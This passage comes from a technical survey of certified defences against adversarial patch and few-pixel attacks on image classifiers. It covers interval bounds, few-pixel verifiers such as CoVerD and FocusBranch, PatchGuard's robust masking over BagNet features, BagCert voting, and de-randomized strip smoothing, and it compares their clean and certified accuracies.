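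The U-net helped little on CIFAR-10. It beat random choice by less than half a percentage point on the small networks, and on the large one it took longer and did slightly worse against 5×5 patches. It helped more on MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, where it raised certified accuracy against 5×5 patches from 49.6% to 53.1%.

Training on a single random location worked much better for convolutional networks than for the fully connected one. Against 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, the two convolutional designs still certified 29% and 32% of images, while the fully connected one certified 3%. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so what it learns at one location presumably carries over to others, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel.

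Chiang and colleagues also tried merging the intervals of neighbouring patch locations partway through the network, so that later layers had fewer to process. This was slower than the other shortcuts and usually less accurate. For the four-layer network and 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, merging 16 neighbours at a time still took 13.6 hours and gave 20.6%, while ten random locations gave 21.9% in one hour.

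### What the guarantee cost

On MNIST, small networks trained on all patch locations certified 91.5% of images against 2×2 patches, with a clean accuracy of 98.5%. Against 5×5 patches, which cover about 3% of a digit image, they certified 60.4%, with a clean accuracy of 92.0%. A standard gradient attack with a 5×5 patch reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 3.3% on MNIST and 0.4% on CIFAR-10.

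The certificates are a real improvement, but clean accuracy drops sharply on photographs. With ordinary training, the large network classifies about 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training against 5×5 patches lowers that by 41 percentage points.

### Any k pixels

Checking every choice of k pixels is impractical for the sparse attacker from the first section, since a 32×32 image has about 46 billion sets of four pixels. Chiang and colleagues avoid this by changing only how they bound the first layer. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, changing one pixel moves a neuron by at most the absolute value of that pixel's weight. So k pixels can move the neuron by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. For a neuron with weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and k = 2, this bound is 0.9. Later layers use ordinary interval arithmetic, so a single pass covers every possible set of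 k pixels.

The bound is loose because it assumes a separate worst-case set of k pixels for each neuron. One neuron can be attacked through pixels in the top left corner and another through pixels in the bottom right, even though the attacker can change only k pixels in total. This hurts convolutional networks most. A 3×3 filter on a grey image has only nine weights, so its four largest make up much of the total, and the bound treats every position in the image as under attack at once. On MNIST with k = 4, a convolutional network with 3×3 filters certified 75.9% of images, while a simple fully connected one certified 90.8%. Enlarging the first filters to 11×11 or 13×13 on CIFAR-10 tightened the bounds, but the fully connected network still did much better.

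Chiang and colleagues compared this method with random ablation, a 2019 defence by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. Random ablation classifies many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels removed at random, and takes a vote. Its certificates hold with high probability. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | MNIST, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 | CIFAR-10, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
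|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 96.0 | 90.8 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 31.2 | 25.6 |
| Random ablation | 90.3 | 79.1 | 29.2 | 68.6 | 61.3 | 45.0 |

The interval method did better than random ablation on the digits and clearly worse on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Part of the difference on CIFAR-10 comes from the networks, because random ablation used ResNet-18, a much stronger design than the interval method's networks with one hidden layer. Random ablation had a clean accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 37.0% to 48.4% for the interval networks. The interval method also used a separately trained network for each k, while random ablation used one network for all three values.

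The CIFAR-10 comparison may even overstate how well the interval method performs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, point out that the method's formula assumes one value per pixel, as in a grey image, but a colour pixel has three. If Chiang and colleagues used the formula unchanged, k = 4 on CIFAR-10 would mean four colour values, only one more than a single pixel has.

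### Lines, rectangles and diamonds

A long thin sticker may not fit inside a certified square. Chiang and colleagues therefore took networks trained on squares and ran the final check with other shapes of about the same area. Each shape got its own proof at every location, so what transfers here is the network's certifiability. Certified accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset | Pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
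|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.6 | – | 92.5 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| MNIST | 25 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.8 | – | 46.1 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

Robustness from training on squares transfers well to other compact shapes. The rectangle column shows the worst result over several widths and lengths, some of which contain slightly more pixels than the square. Lines reduce certified accuracy by at most five points on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST a line of 25 pixels nearly halves it. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to how little a line overlaps with the squares used in training. The line is also almost as long as the image is wide, so it may be able to add a whole stroke to a digit.

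### Why the method stopped at small images

Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet in its original form. A 224×224 ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so each pass through the same convolutional layers takes about 49 times as much computation. A patch of similar relative size has almost 48 times as many possible locations. Certifying one photograph would therefore take over 2,000 times as much computation as certifying a CIFAR-10 image, even if the network did not have to grow.

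Training on 20 random locations avoids most of this work, but those 20 are 2.6% of the possible locations on CIFAR-10 and only 0.05% on ImageNet. The final check must still cover all 37,249 ImageNet locations. Accuracy is probably the harder problem. A classifier for 1,000 kinds of object needs a deeper network, and intervals widen with depth. Certified training already lowered clean accuracy by 41 points with only ten classes.

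### Checking few-pixel attacks on existing networks

Later work with bounds has mostly tried to verify existing networks. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, the successor to the 2023 verifier Calzone. Both verifiers use the same kind of box as Chiang and colleagues, but for scattered pixels. They choose a group of, say, 34 pixels, give each the interval from 0 to 1, and try to prove that the label cannot change. If the proof succeeds, it covers every set of four pixels in the group.

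The verifier then needs a covering design, which is a collection of blocks such that every possible set of four pixels lies within at least one block. For example, given seven points, seven blocks of three can be chosen so that each of the 21 pairs of points lies in one of the blocks. Seven proofs are then enough for all 21 pairs. A 28×28 image has 16 billion sets of four pixels, and in one run CoVerD covered them all with 292,561 blocks, averaging about 34 pixels each.

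Larger blocks require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. In that run, the verifier succeeded on about 94% of blocks with 34 pixels and 66% of blocks with 41. CoVerD divides a failed block into smaller ones that cover the same sets, and calls an exact solver if it reaches single sets of four. For one image and a fully connected network with layers of 200 neurons, the run needed 659,326 bound computations and took about 23 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. Every additional pixel in the attack multiplies the number of sets by more than a hundred. Shapira and colleagues settled 73% of cases within five hours each in their hardest tests, which used five or six pixels.

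Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen improved the bound used inside each block. They calculate how far changing each pixel can move a linear function from its current value, summed over the colour channels, and then take the t largest contributions, where t is the number of pixels the attacker may change. They prove that this gives the function's exact minimum and maximum under a t-pixel attack. The new bound made CoVerD about three times faster on its hardest cases.

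Used alone, even this bound proves very little about most networks that were not trained for it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it on attacks that change a single pixel. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it certified none of the 61 images that a complete verifier had shown to be safe. It also certified none on two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Its best result was 94 out of 97, on a fully connected digit network. The interval-trained network of Chiang and colleagues certified 40.0% of CIFAR-10 images for k = 1 with a cruder bound, which shows how much certification depends on training.

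*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest verifier, which divides up the attacks more flexibly. One case might be that at least two of the four changed pixels lie in a particular set. The bound for that case adds the two largest contributions from the set and the two largest from all the remaining pixels. This can be much lower than the sum of the four largest overall. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier shrinks the set or fixes the position of one more pixel.

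Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons, excluding images with known attacks. With a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD. With six pixels, it verified 367 of 646. Most tests had a limit of half an hour per image on a machine with four H100 processors. CIFAR-10 remained difficult. They tried ten images with a budget of three pixels, and FocusBranch verified four of the five eligible cases. That network had 4,852 neurons, while the CNN7 networks in the previous section have about 230,000 ReLUs.

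### Measuring the share of harmless patches

Another line of work estimates how many of the possible patch contents are harmless. It fixes the patch at one location and looks for regions of pixel values in which the network provably keeps the right label. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, derived from linear bounds on the network. If the regions are too small, the method splits on an undecided ReLU, as in branch and bound. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports that the number of polytopes needed rises sharply with patch size in the centre of the image but not in the corners. The paper suggests that this is because central pixels affect the output more and leave more ReLUs undecided.

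Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended this approach to convolutional networks. They used 32×32 images and patches from 3×3 to 6×6, each at one random location. Within ten minutes, they aimed to find regions of patch contents proven harmless that covered at least 90% of all harmless contents. On traffic signs, they succeeded in 85% of cases for a fully connected network with three layers of 300 neurons and in 70% for a small convolutional network. With the previous version of the method, the rates were 50% and 36%.

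The method also handles unusual patches. To model a sunbeam across a stop sign, Björklund and colleagues let each pixel in an irregular triangle range from its original value up to white, since sunlight can only brighten it. The same intervals would work in Chiang and colleagues' defence.

But even if 99% of the possible patch contents leave the label unchanged, an attacker who chooses the patch needs only one from the remaining 1%. A certificate would have to cover all possible contents at every location. At up to ten minutes per location, checking the 784 positions of a 5×5 patch could take 130 hours for a single image.

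## PatchGuard: a network whose features each see a small region

Chiang and colleagues needed a separate interval calculation for every patch location because, in an ordinary network, the effect of a patch spreads to every class score. PatchGuard, which Xiang and colleagues released in 2020, limits this spread by using small receptive fields, so the proof only has to cover the few features that the patch can reach.

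### How a small patch takes over ResNet-50

In networks like ResNet-50, the convolutional layers produce a grid of features. The network averages these features, and a final linear layer turns the average into class scores. Since both steps are linear, their order doesn't affect the result. If the linear layer comes first, it gives each feature its own class scores, called local logits, and the network averages those. The local logits show how much each feature contributes to the decision.

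Xiang and colleagues examined the local logits of ResNet-50 under attack. They used patches covering 3% of the image, tried five random locations per image and optimised each patch for 500 steps. One of their test sets was ImageNette, which contains photographs from ten easily recognized ImageNet classes. On this set, the attack raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%. They attribute this mainly to ResNet-50's receptive field of 483×483 pixels.

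The network misclassified 99.1% of the images even though more than 40% of the local predictions were still right. The patch had produced extremely large logits for the wrong class, and averaging does not limit their effect. If 48 of 49 features each favour the right class by 10, a single feature that favours a wrong class by 500 outweighs their total of 480. A defence therefore has to reduce the number of features a patch can reach and limit how much each feature can influence the combined result.

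### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019) had already built a suitable network in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, but their purpose was to trace how each part of an image contributes to its classification. They started from ResNet-50, replaced most of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which take nothing from neighbouring positions, and changed some of the strides. A stride is the size of the step by which a layer moves across its input, and larger strides leave neighbouring features further apart.

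A 3×3 convolution widens the receptive field by twice the spacing between its input features. Late in ResNet-50, where that spacing is 32 pixels, each one adds 64 pixels. BagNet-17 keeps only four 3×3 convolutions, with input spacings of 1, 1, 2 and 4 pixels, so its receptive field is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 17 pixels wide. BagNet-33 keeps a fifth, with an input spacing of 8 pixels. In both networks, neighbouring features in the final layer are 8 pixels apart.

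BagNet then averages the local logits without regard to their position. Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, counting an image as correct if the true class was among the five highest scores. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning for images in 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%.

### Counting the features a patch can reach

Consider one side of the image. A patch is p pixels wide and a receptive field is r pixels wide. They overlap if the field starts at any of the patch's p pixels or at any of the r − 1 pixels before it, which makes p + r − 1 starting positions. With a stride of s, a field starts only every s pixels, so the number of features per side that a patch can reach is at most

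⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

For a 32×32 patch and BagNet-17, this gives 48/8 = 6 features per side, or 36 in all. The network has 26×26 = 676 features on a 224×224 photograph, so the patch can reach 5.3% of them, although it covers only about 2% of the photograph. For BagNet-33, the same patch can reach 64/8 = 8 features per side, or 64 of 24×24 = 576, which is 11.1%. A 192×192 patch reaches all 26 features per side of BagNet-17, and Xiang and colleagues note that PatchGuard can then do no better than guess.

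The affected features also form a compact block, which makes the proof easier. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of eleven local predictions, where R is right and W is wrong:

R R W R R W R R W R R

The right class leads by eight votes to three, and a patch can change three adjacent predictions. The simple voting rule requires a lead of more than twice the number of corrupted votes, so it rejects the image because the lead is five and would have to be more than six. But any three adjacent predictions include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can change only two correct predictions, and the right class still wins by six votes to five.

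### Clipping

The proofs for Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert can all use the same notation. For a block of k features that a patch might reach, let O_c be the sum of class c's local values outside the block. The attacker cannot change O_c, so the defender can compute it from the clean image. Let y be the true class and j a rival. Each proof compares the lead O_y − O_j with the largest advantage the attacker can give j over y inside the block, and the lead has to be larger for every block and every rival.

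Clipped BagNet, which Zhanyuan Zhang, David Wagner and colleagues proposed in 2020, squeezes every local logit u into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh(0.05u − 1) and then adds up the results. According to Xiang and colleagues, it certifies an image if

O_y − O_j > 2k.

In the worst case, the attacker pushes the true class to −1 and the rival to 1 at all k features. Each of these features takes 2 off the true class's lead, so the true class still wins if its lead from the other features is above 2k. For a block of 36 features, the other 640 have to produce a lead of more than 72, or about 0.11 each on average.

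This allowance for the attacker is large compared with what ordinary features contribute. A logit must be around 60 for its clipped value to come near 1, and the attacker's values stay in the sum at full strength. But clipping doesn't depend on where the corrupted features are. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a related defence for object detectors, can use clipping to handle several patches, while PatchGuard's masking can handle them only to a limited extent.

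### Masking the strongest window

PatchGuard removes suspicious features instead of limiting their size. Its aggregation method, robust masking, works on one class at a time:

1. Take the local logits for the class and set negative ones to zero. Otherwise a single hugely negative value could sink the true class.
2. Slide a window of the size given by the formula (6×6 in the example) over the grid and find the position where the logits add up to the most.
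3. Set everything in that window to zero and add up the rest.

The class with the highest remaining sum is the prediction.

This limits a rival class j to at most O_j, the evidence that the clean image already gave for j outside the block. If the attacker puts evidence e for j into the block, the total is O_j + e. The block is one of the possible windows, so the strongest window contains at least e, and masking it leaves at most O_j.

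An attacker who makes the values in the block large gains nothing, because the block becomes the strongest window and PatchGuard removes it. Keeping the values small enough to avoid this doesn't help either, because PatchGuard then masks another window with at least as much evidence.

The true class suffers most when the attacker sets all its values in the block to zero. Any evidence he left there would raise the total by at least as much as it raised the strongest window. PatchGuard then masks the strongest window in what remains, because it masks every class. If M_y is the evidence in that window, the true class keeps O_y − M_y. The image therefore gets a certificate if O_y − M_y > O_j, or

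O_y − O_j > M_y.

Suppose each of the eleven predictions in the row counts as one vote, and all the wrong ones are for the same class. The attacker changes the first three predictions to that class, which then has five votes to the right class's six. PatchGuard's mask for the wrong class removes those three votes, leaving two. Its mask for the right class removes two votes, leaving four, so the right class wins.

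PatchGuard masks a window for every class even when the image has no patch. This does little harm because BagNet's predictions rarely depend on a single window. When Xiang and colleagues masked 6×6 windows at every position, BagNet-17 averaged 95.8% accuracy on ImageNette, compared with 95.9% without a mask.

PatchGuard also tested a version that masks a window only if it contains more than a fraction T of the class's evidence. An attacker can then stay just below the threshold, which raises the limit on the rival class's evidence from O_j to O_j/(1 − T). With T at 0.6, certified accuracy on ImageNette against patches covering 2% of the image fell from 86.7% to 38.7%, while clean accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. With T at 1, which switches masking off, PatchGuard certified nothing, so small receptive fields alone give no guarantee if the network adds up unbounded logits.

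### BagCert: training on the certification condition

Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard both add a secure aggregation step to an existing network design. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, built the aggregation into the network from the start. Their defence, BagCert, turns each local logit into a vote, 1 if it is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A region can vote for several classes or for none, and the class with the most votes wins. BagCert certifies an image if

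O_y − O_j > k.

At each of the k affected regions, the attacker can at worst replace a vote for y with one for j, which makes the local difference −1. The block can therefore reduce the lead from the regions outside it by at most k. In the row of eleven, that lead is 6 − 2 = 4, which is above 3. Metzen and Yatsura found that checking each block separately certified about three percentage points more images than the simple voting rule, with the same network.

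Apart from the scale of the values, this is the same condition as Clipped BagNet's. The main advance is in the training. Metzen and Yatsura start from the simple rule, which requires a total lead L above 2k and so certifies against every block smaller than L/2. If all block sizes up to a maximum K are equally likely, the share of sizes that the rule fails to certify against is 1 − L/(2K), which falls steadily until L reaches 2K. Training therefore rewards a larger lead over the closest rival only until L reaches 2K.

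Their best CIFAR-10 setting requires a lead of half the 1,024 regions, which makes K equal to 256, or 16×16. With a receptive field of 7 pixels and a stride of 1, this is exactly the block of regions that a 10×10 patch can affect. The trained network certified some images against patches up to 10×10.

Hard votes have no usable gradient, so training replaces the step function's gradient with that of a smooth curve, the sigmoid. When Metzen and Yatsura used sigmoid values as the votes themselves, four of five training runs collapsed. Training with softmax values, which make each region divide a single vote among the classes, was reliable but gave lower accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura think dividing a single vote is too restrictive for small, ambiguous regions.

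Experiments with BagNet also support this. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each of BagNet-33's local logits with 0 or 1, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points at the best thresholds. When Xiang and colleagues allowed each region of BagNet-17 only one vote, for its top class, certified accuracy on ImageNette fell from 86.7% to 74.1%. They attribute the drop to having trained the network to add up logits.

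BagCert's votes could also work with PatchGuard's masking. A window of k regions contains at most k votes, so M_y can never exceed k. When the window and the block have the same size, masking therefore certifies every image that voting does, and possibly more. Metzen and Yatsura suggest this combination for future work. They also suggest using interval bound propagation to find which votes a patch can actually change, which would require extra passes through the network.

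### What they certified

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent. PatchGuard uses BagNet-17 here, and the figures for Clipped BagNet come from Xiang and colleagues. Metzen and Yatsura show BagCert's clean accuracy on ImageNet only in a graph.

| Defence | ImageNette, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2×2 patch | CIFAR-10, 5×5 patch | ImageNet, 1% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | ImageNet, 3% patch |
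|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 94.9 / 60.9 | 84.2 / 44.2 | 84.2 / 9.3 | 49.5 / 13.4 | 49.5 / 7.1 | 49.5 / 3.1 |
| PatchGuard | 95.0 / 86.7 | 84.5 / 63.8 | 83.9 / 47.3 | 55.1 / 32.3 | 54.6 / 26.0 | 54.1 / 19.7 |
| BagCert | – | – | 86 / 60 | – | – / 22.9 | – |

Against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, BagCert beats the large interval-trained network of Chiang and colleagues by about 38 percentage points in clean accuracy and just under 30 in certified accuracy. These defences also work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

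PatchGuard's lead over Clipped BagNet comes from both masking and extra training. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet for another 20 epochs with a mask over the window that held the most evidence for the true class, which teaches the network not to rely on a single spot. On ImageNet with 2% patches, PatchGuard certified 13.3% of images without this training and 26.0% with it. Clipped BagNet, trained in the ordinary way, certified 7.1%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the training. On ImageNette, most of the gain came from masking, since PatchGuard certified 83.8% without the extra training.

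Metzen and Yatsura report that BagCert beats PatchGuard on ImageNet, but they used the May 2020 preprint of PatchGuard. The later version certifies 26.0%, compared with BagCert's 22.9%. On CIFAR-10, BagCert clearly beats PatchGuard with BagNet, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using voting instead of masking, because the networks and training also differed. BagCert trained a network designed for 32×32 images for 350 epochs, while PatchGuard enlarged the images to 192×192 and adapted a BagNet trained on ImageNet.

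Overestimating the patch size only slightly reduces the share of images PatchGuard can certify. On ImageNette, it certified 89.0% of images against 1% patches with a mask of matching size and 87.1% with a mask meant for 3% patches. Even against a 96×96 patch, which covers 18% of the image and can hide the whole object, it certified 50.7%.

Long patches need a differently shaped window. Xiang and colleagues tried rectangles from 16×144 to 144×16 pixels, and certified accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 80.7% on ImageNette and from 11.7% to 15.3% on ImageNet. BagCert certified at least 40% of CIFAR-10 images against every rectangle of 24 pixels, including a 24×1 line.

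### Choosing the receptive field

A larger receptive field gives each feature more information about the image, but also lets a patch affect more features. Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard with three versions of BagNet. For each version, the table lists the number of features that a 32×32 patch can affect on a 224×224 photograph, then clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Features reached | ImageNette, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2×2 patch | CIFAR-10, 8×8 patch |
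|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 25 of 729 | 91.8 / 82.8 | 75.7 / 62.4 | 75.0 / 37.5 |
| BagNet-17 | 36 of 676 | 95.0 / 86.7 | 84.5 / 63.8 | 83.3 / 26.8 |
| BagNet-33 | 64 of 576 | 96.3 / 86.0 | 89.8 / 61.0 | 87.9 / 20.6 |

Clean accuracy always rises with the receptive field, but the best receptive field for certified accuracy depends on the patch size. Against 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, the three networks' certified accuracies are within three points of each other. Against 8×8 patches, BagNet-9 certifies almost twice as many images as BagNet-33, despite much lower clean accuracy. By the formula, a patch of this size can affect 9% of BagNet-9's features on the enlarged image and 25% of BagNet-33's.

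The proofs count every feature in the block as fully corrupted, which is pessimistic. A feature depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field, so a patch that overlaps only the edge has little influence on it. Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert with optimised patches at the location that looked weakest. Votes in the middle of the block usually flipped, but those near its boundary were much harder to change. Accuracy under this attack peaked at a slightly larger receptive field than certified accuracy did. Some of the gap between the two accuracies may also be due to the attack, which tried only one location and one target class per image.

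### One pass through the network

One way to get local predictions is to cut the image into small pieces and classify each one separately. A convolutional network produces the same predictions in a single pass, because neighbouring regions share most of their intermediate results. Masking and voting then only require adding up numbers in the grid, whereas PatchCleanser has to run the network again for every masked image.

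The certificate needs no further passes either. For BagNet-17 and a 32×32 patch, the 6×6 block has 21² = 441 possible positions, and the defender evaluates the inequality at each one using the features of the clean image. Chiang and colleagues' method would need 37,249 interval passes for the same photograph. BagCert speeds up the sums with a table of running totals, which gives the sum over any rectangle in four look-ups.

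According to Metzen and Yatsura's table, BagCert with a receptive field of 7 certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 40.6 seconds on one V100 graphics processor. (Their text gives 43.2 seconds, which the table lists for the next larger receptive field.) The version of de-randomized smoothing that classifies separate image blocks took 788 seconds. BagCert took about seven minutes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

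Xiang and colleagues measured 11.8 milliseconds per image for ResNet-50, 12.1 for BagNet-17 and 16.6 for BagNet-17 with robust masking. Brendel and Bethge found a much larger difference between BagNet and ResNet-50 in batches of 64 images, with BagNet processing about 155 images per second and ResNet-50 processing 570. BagNet is slower because its smaller strides leave it with larger grids to compute. Classifying one image at a time probably makes this difference smaller, because a single image doesn't keep the processor busy.

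### Why local features lose accuracy

Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from BagNet. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of images correctly and BagNet-17 classifies 56.5%. Robust masking against 2% patches lowers BagNet-17's accuracy by another 1.9 points. On ImageNette, where the ten classes are easy to tell apart, the gap between the two networks is 3.7 points.

A region of 17×17 pixels can show fur, an eye or a few letters, but rarely a whole object. Brendel and Bethge looked at which regions gave BagNet the most evidence for each class. BagNet identified the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often hold the fish up for the camera. It also misclassified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the picture included pieces of green cucumber with apple-like edges.

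BagNet also ignores how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. In their tests, the more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image. BagNet's small receptive fields prevent such interactions before the last layer, and summing the local logits does not introduce them.

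On CIFAR-10 the regions contain even less information. A 17×17 region of the enlarged image corresponds to about 3×3 original pixels, and Xiang and colleagues note that people often can't recognize anything in pieces this small. Most local predictions are therefore wrong, and the network classifies an image correctly only if the few correct ones have large logits. This makes it more sensitive to masking. BagNet-17 misclassified 14.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but for 27.0% there was at least one 6×6 window whose removal led to a wrong label. The figures on ImageNette were 4.1% and 7.3%.

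## De-randomized smoothing: voting over strips of the image

BagNet and BagCert are built so that each vote depends on a small region. A defender can also get local votes from an ordinary network by hiding most of the image before each vote. This approach grew out of randomized smoothing, in which the defender makes many randomly altered copies of an image, for instance by adding noise or deleting pixels, classifies them and returns the most common label. An attacked image produces many of the same copies as the original, so a label that wins clearly enough on the original also wins on every attacked version. But there are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the defender estimates the vote from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated high probability.

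Random ablation, the 2019 defence against sparse attacks, works badly against patches. If each copy of a CIFAR-10 image keeps 25 of the 1,024 pixels, about 46% of the copies contain at least one pixel from a 5×5 patch, so a label needs more than 96% of the vote to be safe. If each copy keeps 50 pixels, 72% of the copies contain part of the patch, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that random ablation certified 13.3% of images when copies kept 25 pixels and none when they kept 50.

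The pixels of a patch are adjacent, so keeping adjacent pixels makes overlap with the patch less likely. If the 25 kept pixels form a 5×5 block, only 81 of the 1,024 possible blocks (8%) overlap the patch. There are also few enough blocks for the defender to classify them all instead of a random sample, which makes the certificate exact.

### Counting the votes a patch can reach

Levine and Feizi got their best results with vertical strips that are b pixels wide and as tall as the image. A strip can start at any column and wraps around if it runs past the right edge, so an image w pixels wide has w strips. The network classifies each strip with the rest of the image hidden, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction.

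The number of votes that a patch m pixels wide can reach follows from the same count that PatchGuard uses along one side of the image, with a stride of 1:

Δ = m + b − 1.

As in any majority vote, each corrupted strip can reduce the winner's lead by two. If n_c and n_j are the vote counts of the winner c and a rival j, c is safe from j if

n_c − n_j > 2Δ.

Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower index, so a lead of exactly 2Δ is enough if c has a lower index than j. The image gets a certificate if c's lead over every other class is large enough.

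On CIFAR-10 with b = 4 and m = 5, a patch can reach 8 of the 32 votes, so a lead of more than 16 votes is enough. If "dog" beats "cat" by 25 votes to 7, the attacker can narrow this to 17 to 15, but "dog" still wins. For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used strips 25 pixels wide and 42×42 patches, so a patch can reach 66 votes and the lead must exceed 132, which is 59% of the 224 votes for an image 224 pixels wide.

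The proof doesn't depend on the patch's height, because every strip runs from the top of the image to the bottom. A certificate against a 5×5 patch therefore covers a bar 5 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. A long horizontal bar is much harder to defend against, since it crosses most of the strips.

Li, Zhang and Xie (2022) prove a more general form of the rule in *ViP*. For any collection of classifiers, if no allowed attack can change more than *k* of their predictions, none can overturn a lead of more than 2*k* votes.

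### What exact counting gained

Levine and Feizi also ran a random version of strip voting, which estimated the vote from 10,000 random draws per image even though each CIFAR-10 image has only 32 strips. At its best strip width, it certified 50.4% of validation images against 5×5 patches, while exact counting certified 57.4%. Part of the difference is sampling error. The random version also estimates only the winner's share and assumes all the other votes go to a single rival, so with b = 4 it needs more than 24 of the 32 votes. With exact counts, 20 votes are enough if no rival has more than three.

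Exact counting also makes it easy to let a strip abstain or vote for several classes. In the best version, a strip votes for every class that the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. The proof still holds, because an attacked strip can change each class's count by at most one. This voting rule raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 22.2% to 53.2%, presumably because many strips of a digit image are completely black and would otherwise vote for an arbitrary class. On CIFAR-10, it added less than one percentage point.

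On the CIFAR-10 test images, strip voting reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches, 36 and 27 points higher than the interval method of Chiang and colleagues. Training took 2.5 GPU hours, about a sixth of the interval method's time. On digits, strip voting certified 52.4% of images, eight points less than the interval method. On ImageNet, it certified 13.9% of images against 42×42 patches, with 44.6% clean accuracy.

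### Strips or square blocks

With square blocks of side b, an m×m patch reaches (m + b − 1)² votes. The best block size on CIFAR-10 was 12×12, which is closely comparable to a strip of width 4. The block contains 144 pixels and the strip 128, and a 5×5 patch can reach exactly a quarter of the votes with either. According to the appendix of Levine and Feizi, strips certified 58.1% of validation images and blocks 56.1%, while the gap on digits was nine points.

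Blocks are also much slower than strips, because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 block positions and only 32 strip positions. Certifying one image took 0.17 GPU seconds with blocks and 0.006 with strips. A full-size ImageNet photograph has 50,176 block positions.

Later work made blocks practical on ImageNet but still found strips better. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports up to five points lower certified accuracy with blocks than with strips on its largest transformer. Among the best block sizes was 75×75 pixels. A 32×32 patch overlaps 22% of these blocks, the same share as for strips of width 19, even though each block contains more pixels than a strip. Strips probably do better because they cross the whole height of the photograph and are more likely to include part of the object.

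Li, Zhang and Xie considered hiding a large square and keeping everything around it. With a hidden square of about 200×200 pixels, a 32×32 patch would affect roughly 20,000 of the 50,000 predictions, so the winning class would need a lead of about 40,000 votes.

### An ordinary network with a narrow view

Levine and Feizi used standard ResNets as their strip classifiers, changed only to accept extra colour channels that mark hidden pixels. Salman and colleagues later found that painting the hidden pixels black works as well. The network's receptive fields can be as large as usual, but each vote depends only on the strip because all the pixels outside it are hidden. This is why the survey by Xiang and colleagues lists strip voting under small receptive fields.

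Unlike BagNet, an ordinary network can relate distant parts of a strip, such as a dog's head and its paws. Strip voting is slow, however, because every vote takes a separate pass through the network. Salman and colleagues found that an undefended ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds to classify 1,024 photographs on an A100 graphics processor, while voting over all 224 strips took 149.5 seconds.

Small objects are another problem. With strips of width 19 and a 32×32 patch, the winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes to be certified. An object less than 83 pixels wide appears in at most 100 strips, so a correct prediction can't be certified unless some strips without the object also vote for the right class. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that clean accuracy may also suffer when the useful evidence is confined to a small region.

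### Vision transformers and hidden tokens

Most of a strip image is blank, but a convolutional network has to process all of it. A vision transformer (ViT) can skip the blank parts. It cuts the image into squares, usually 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. In every layer, a step called self-attention combines information from all the tokens.

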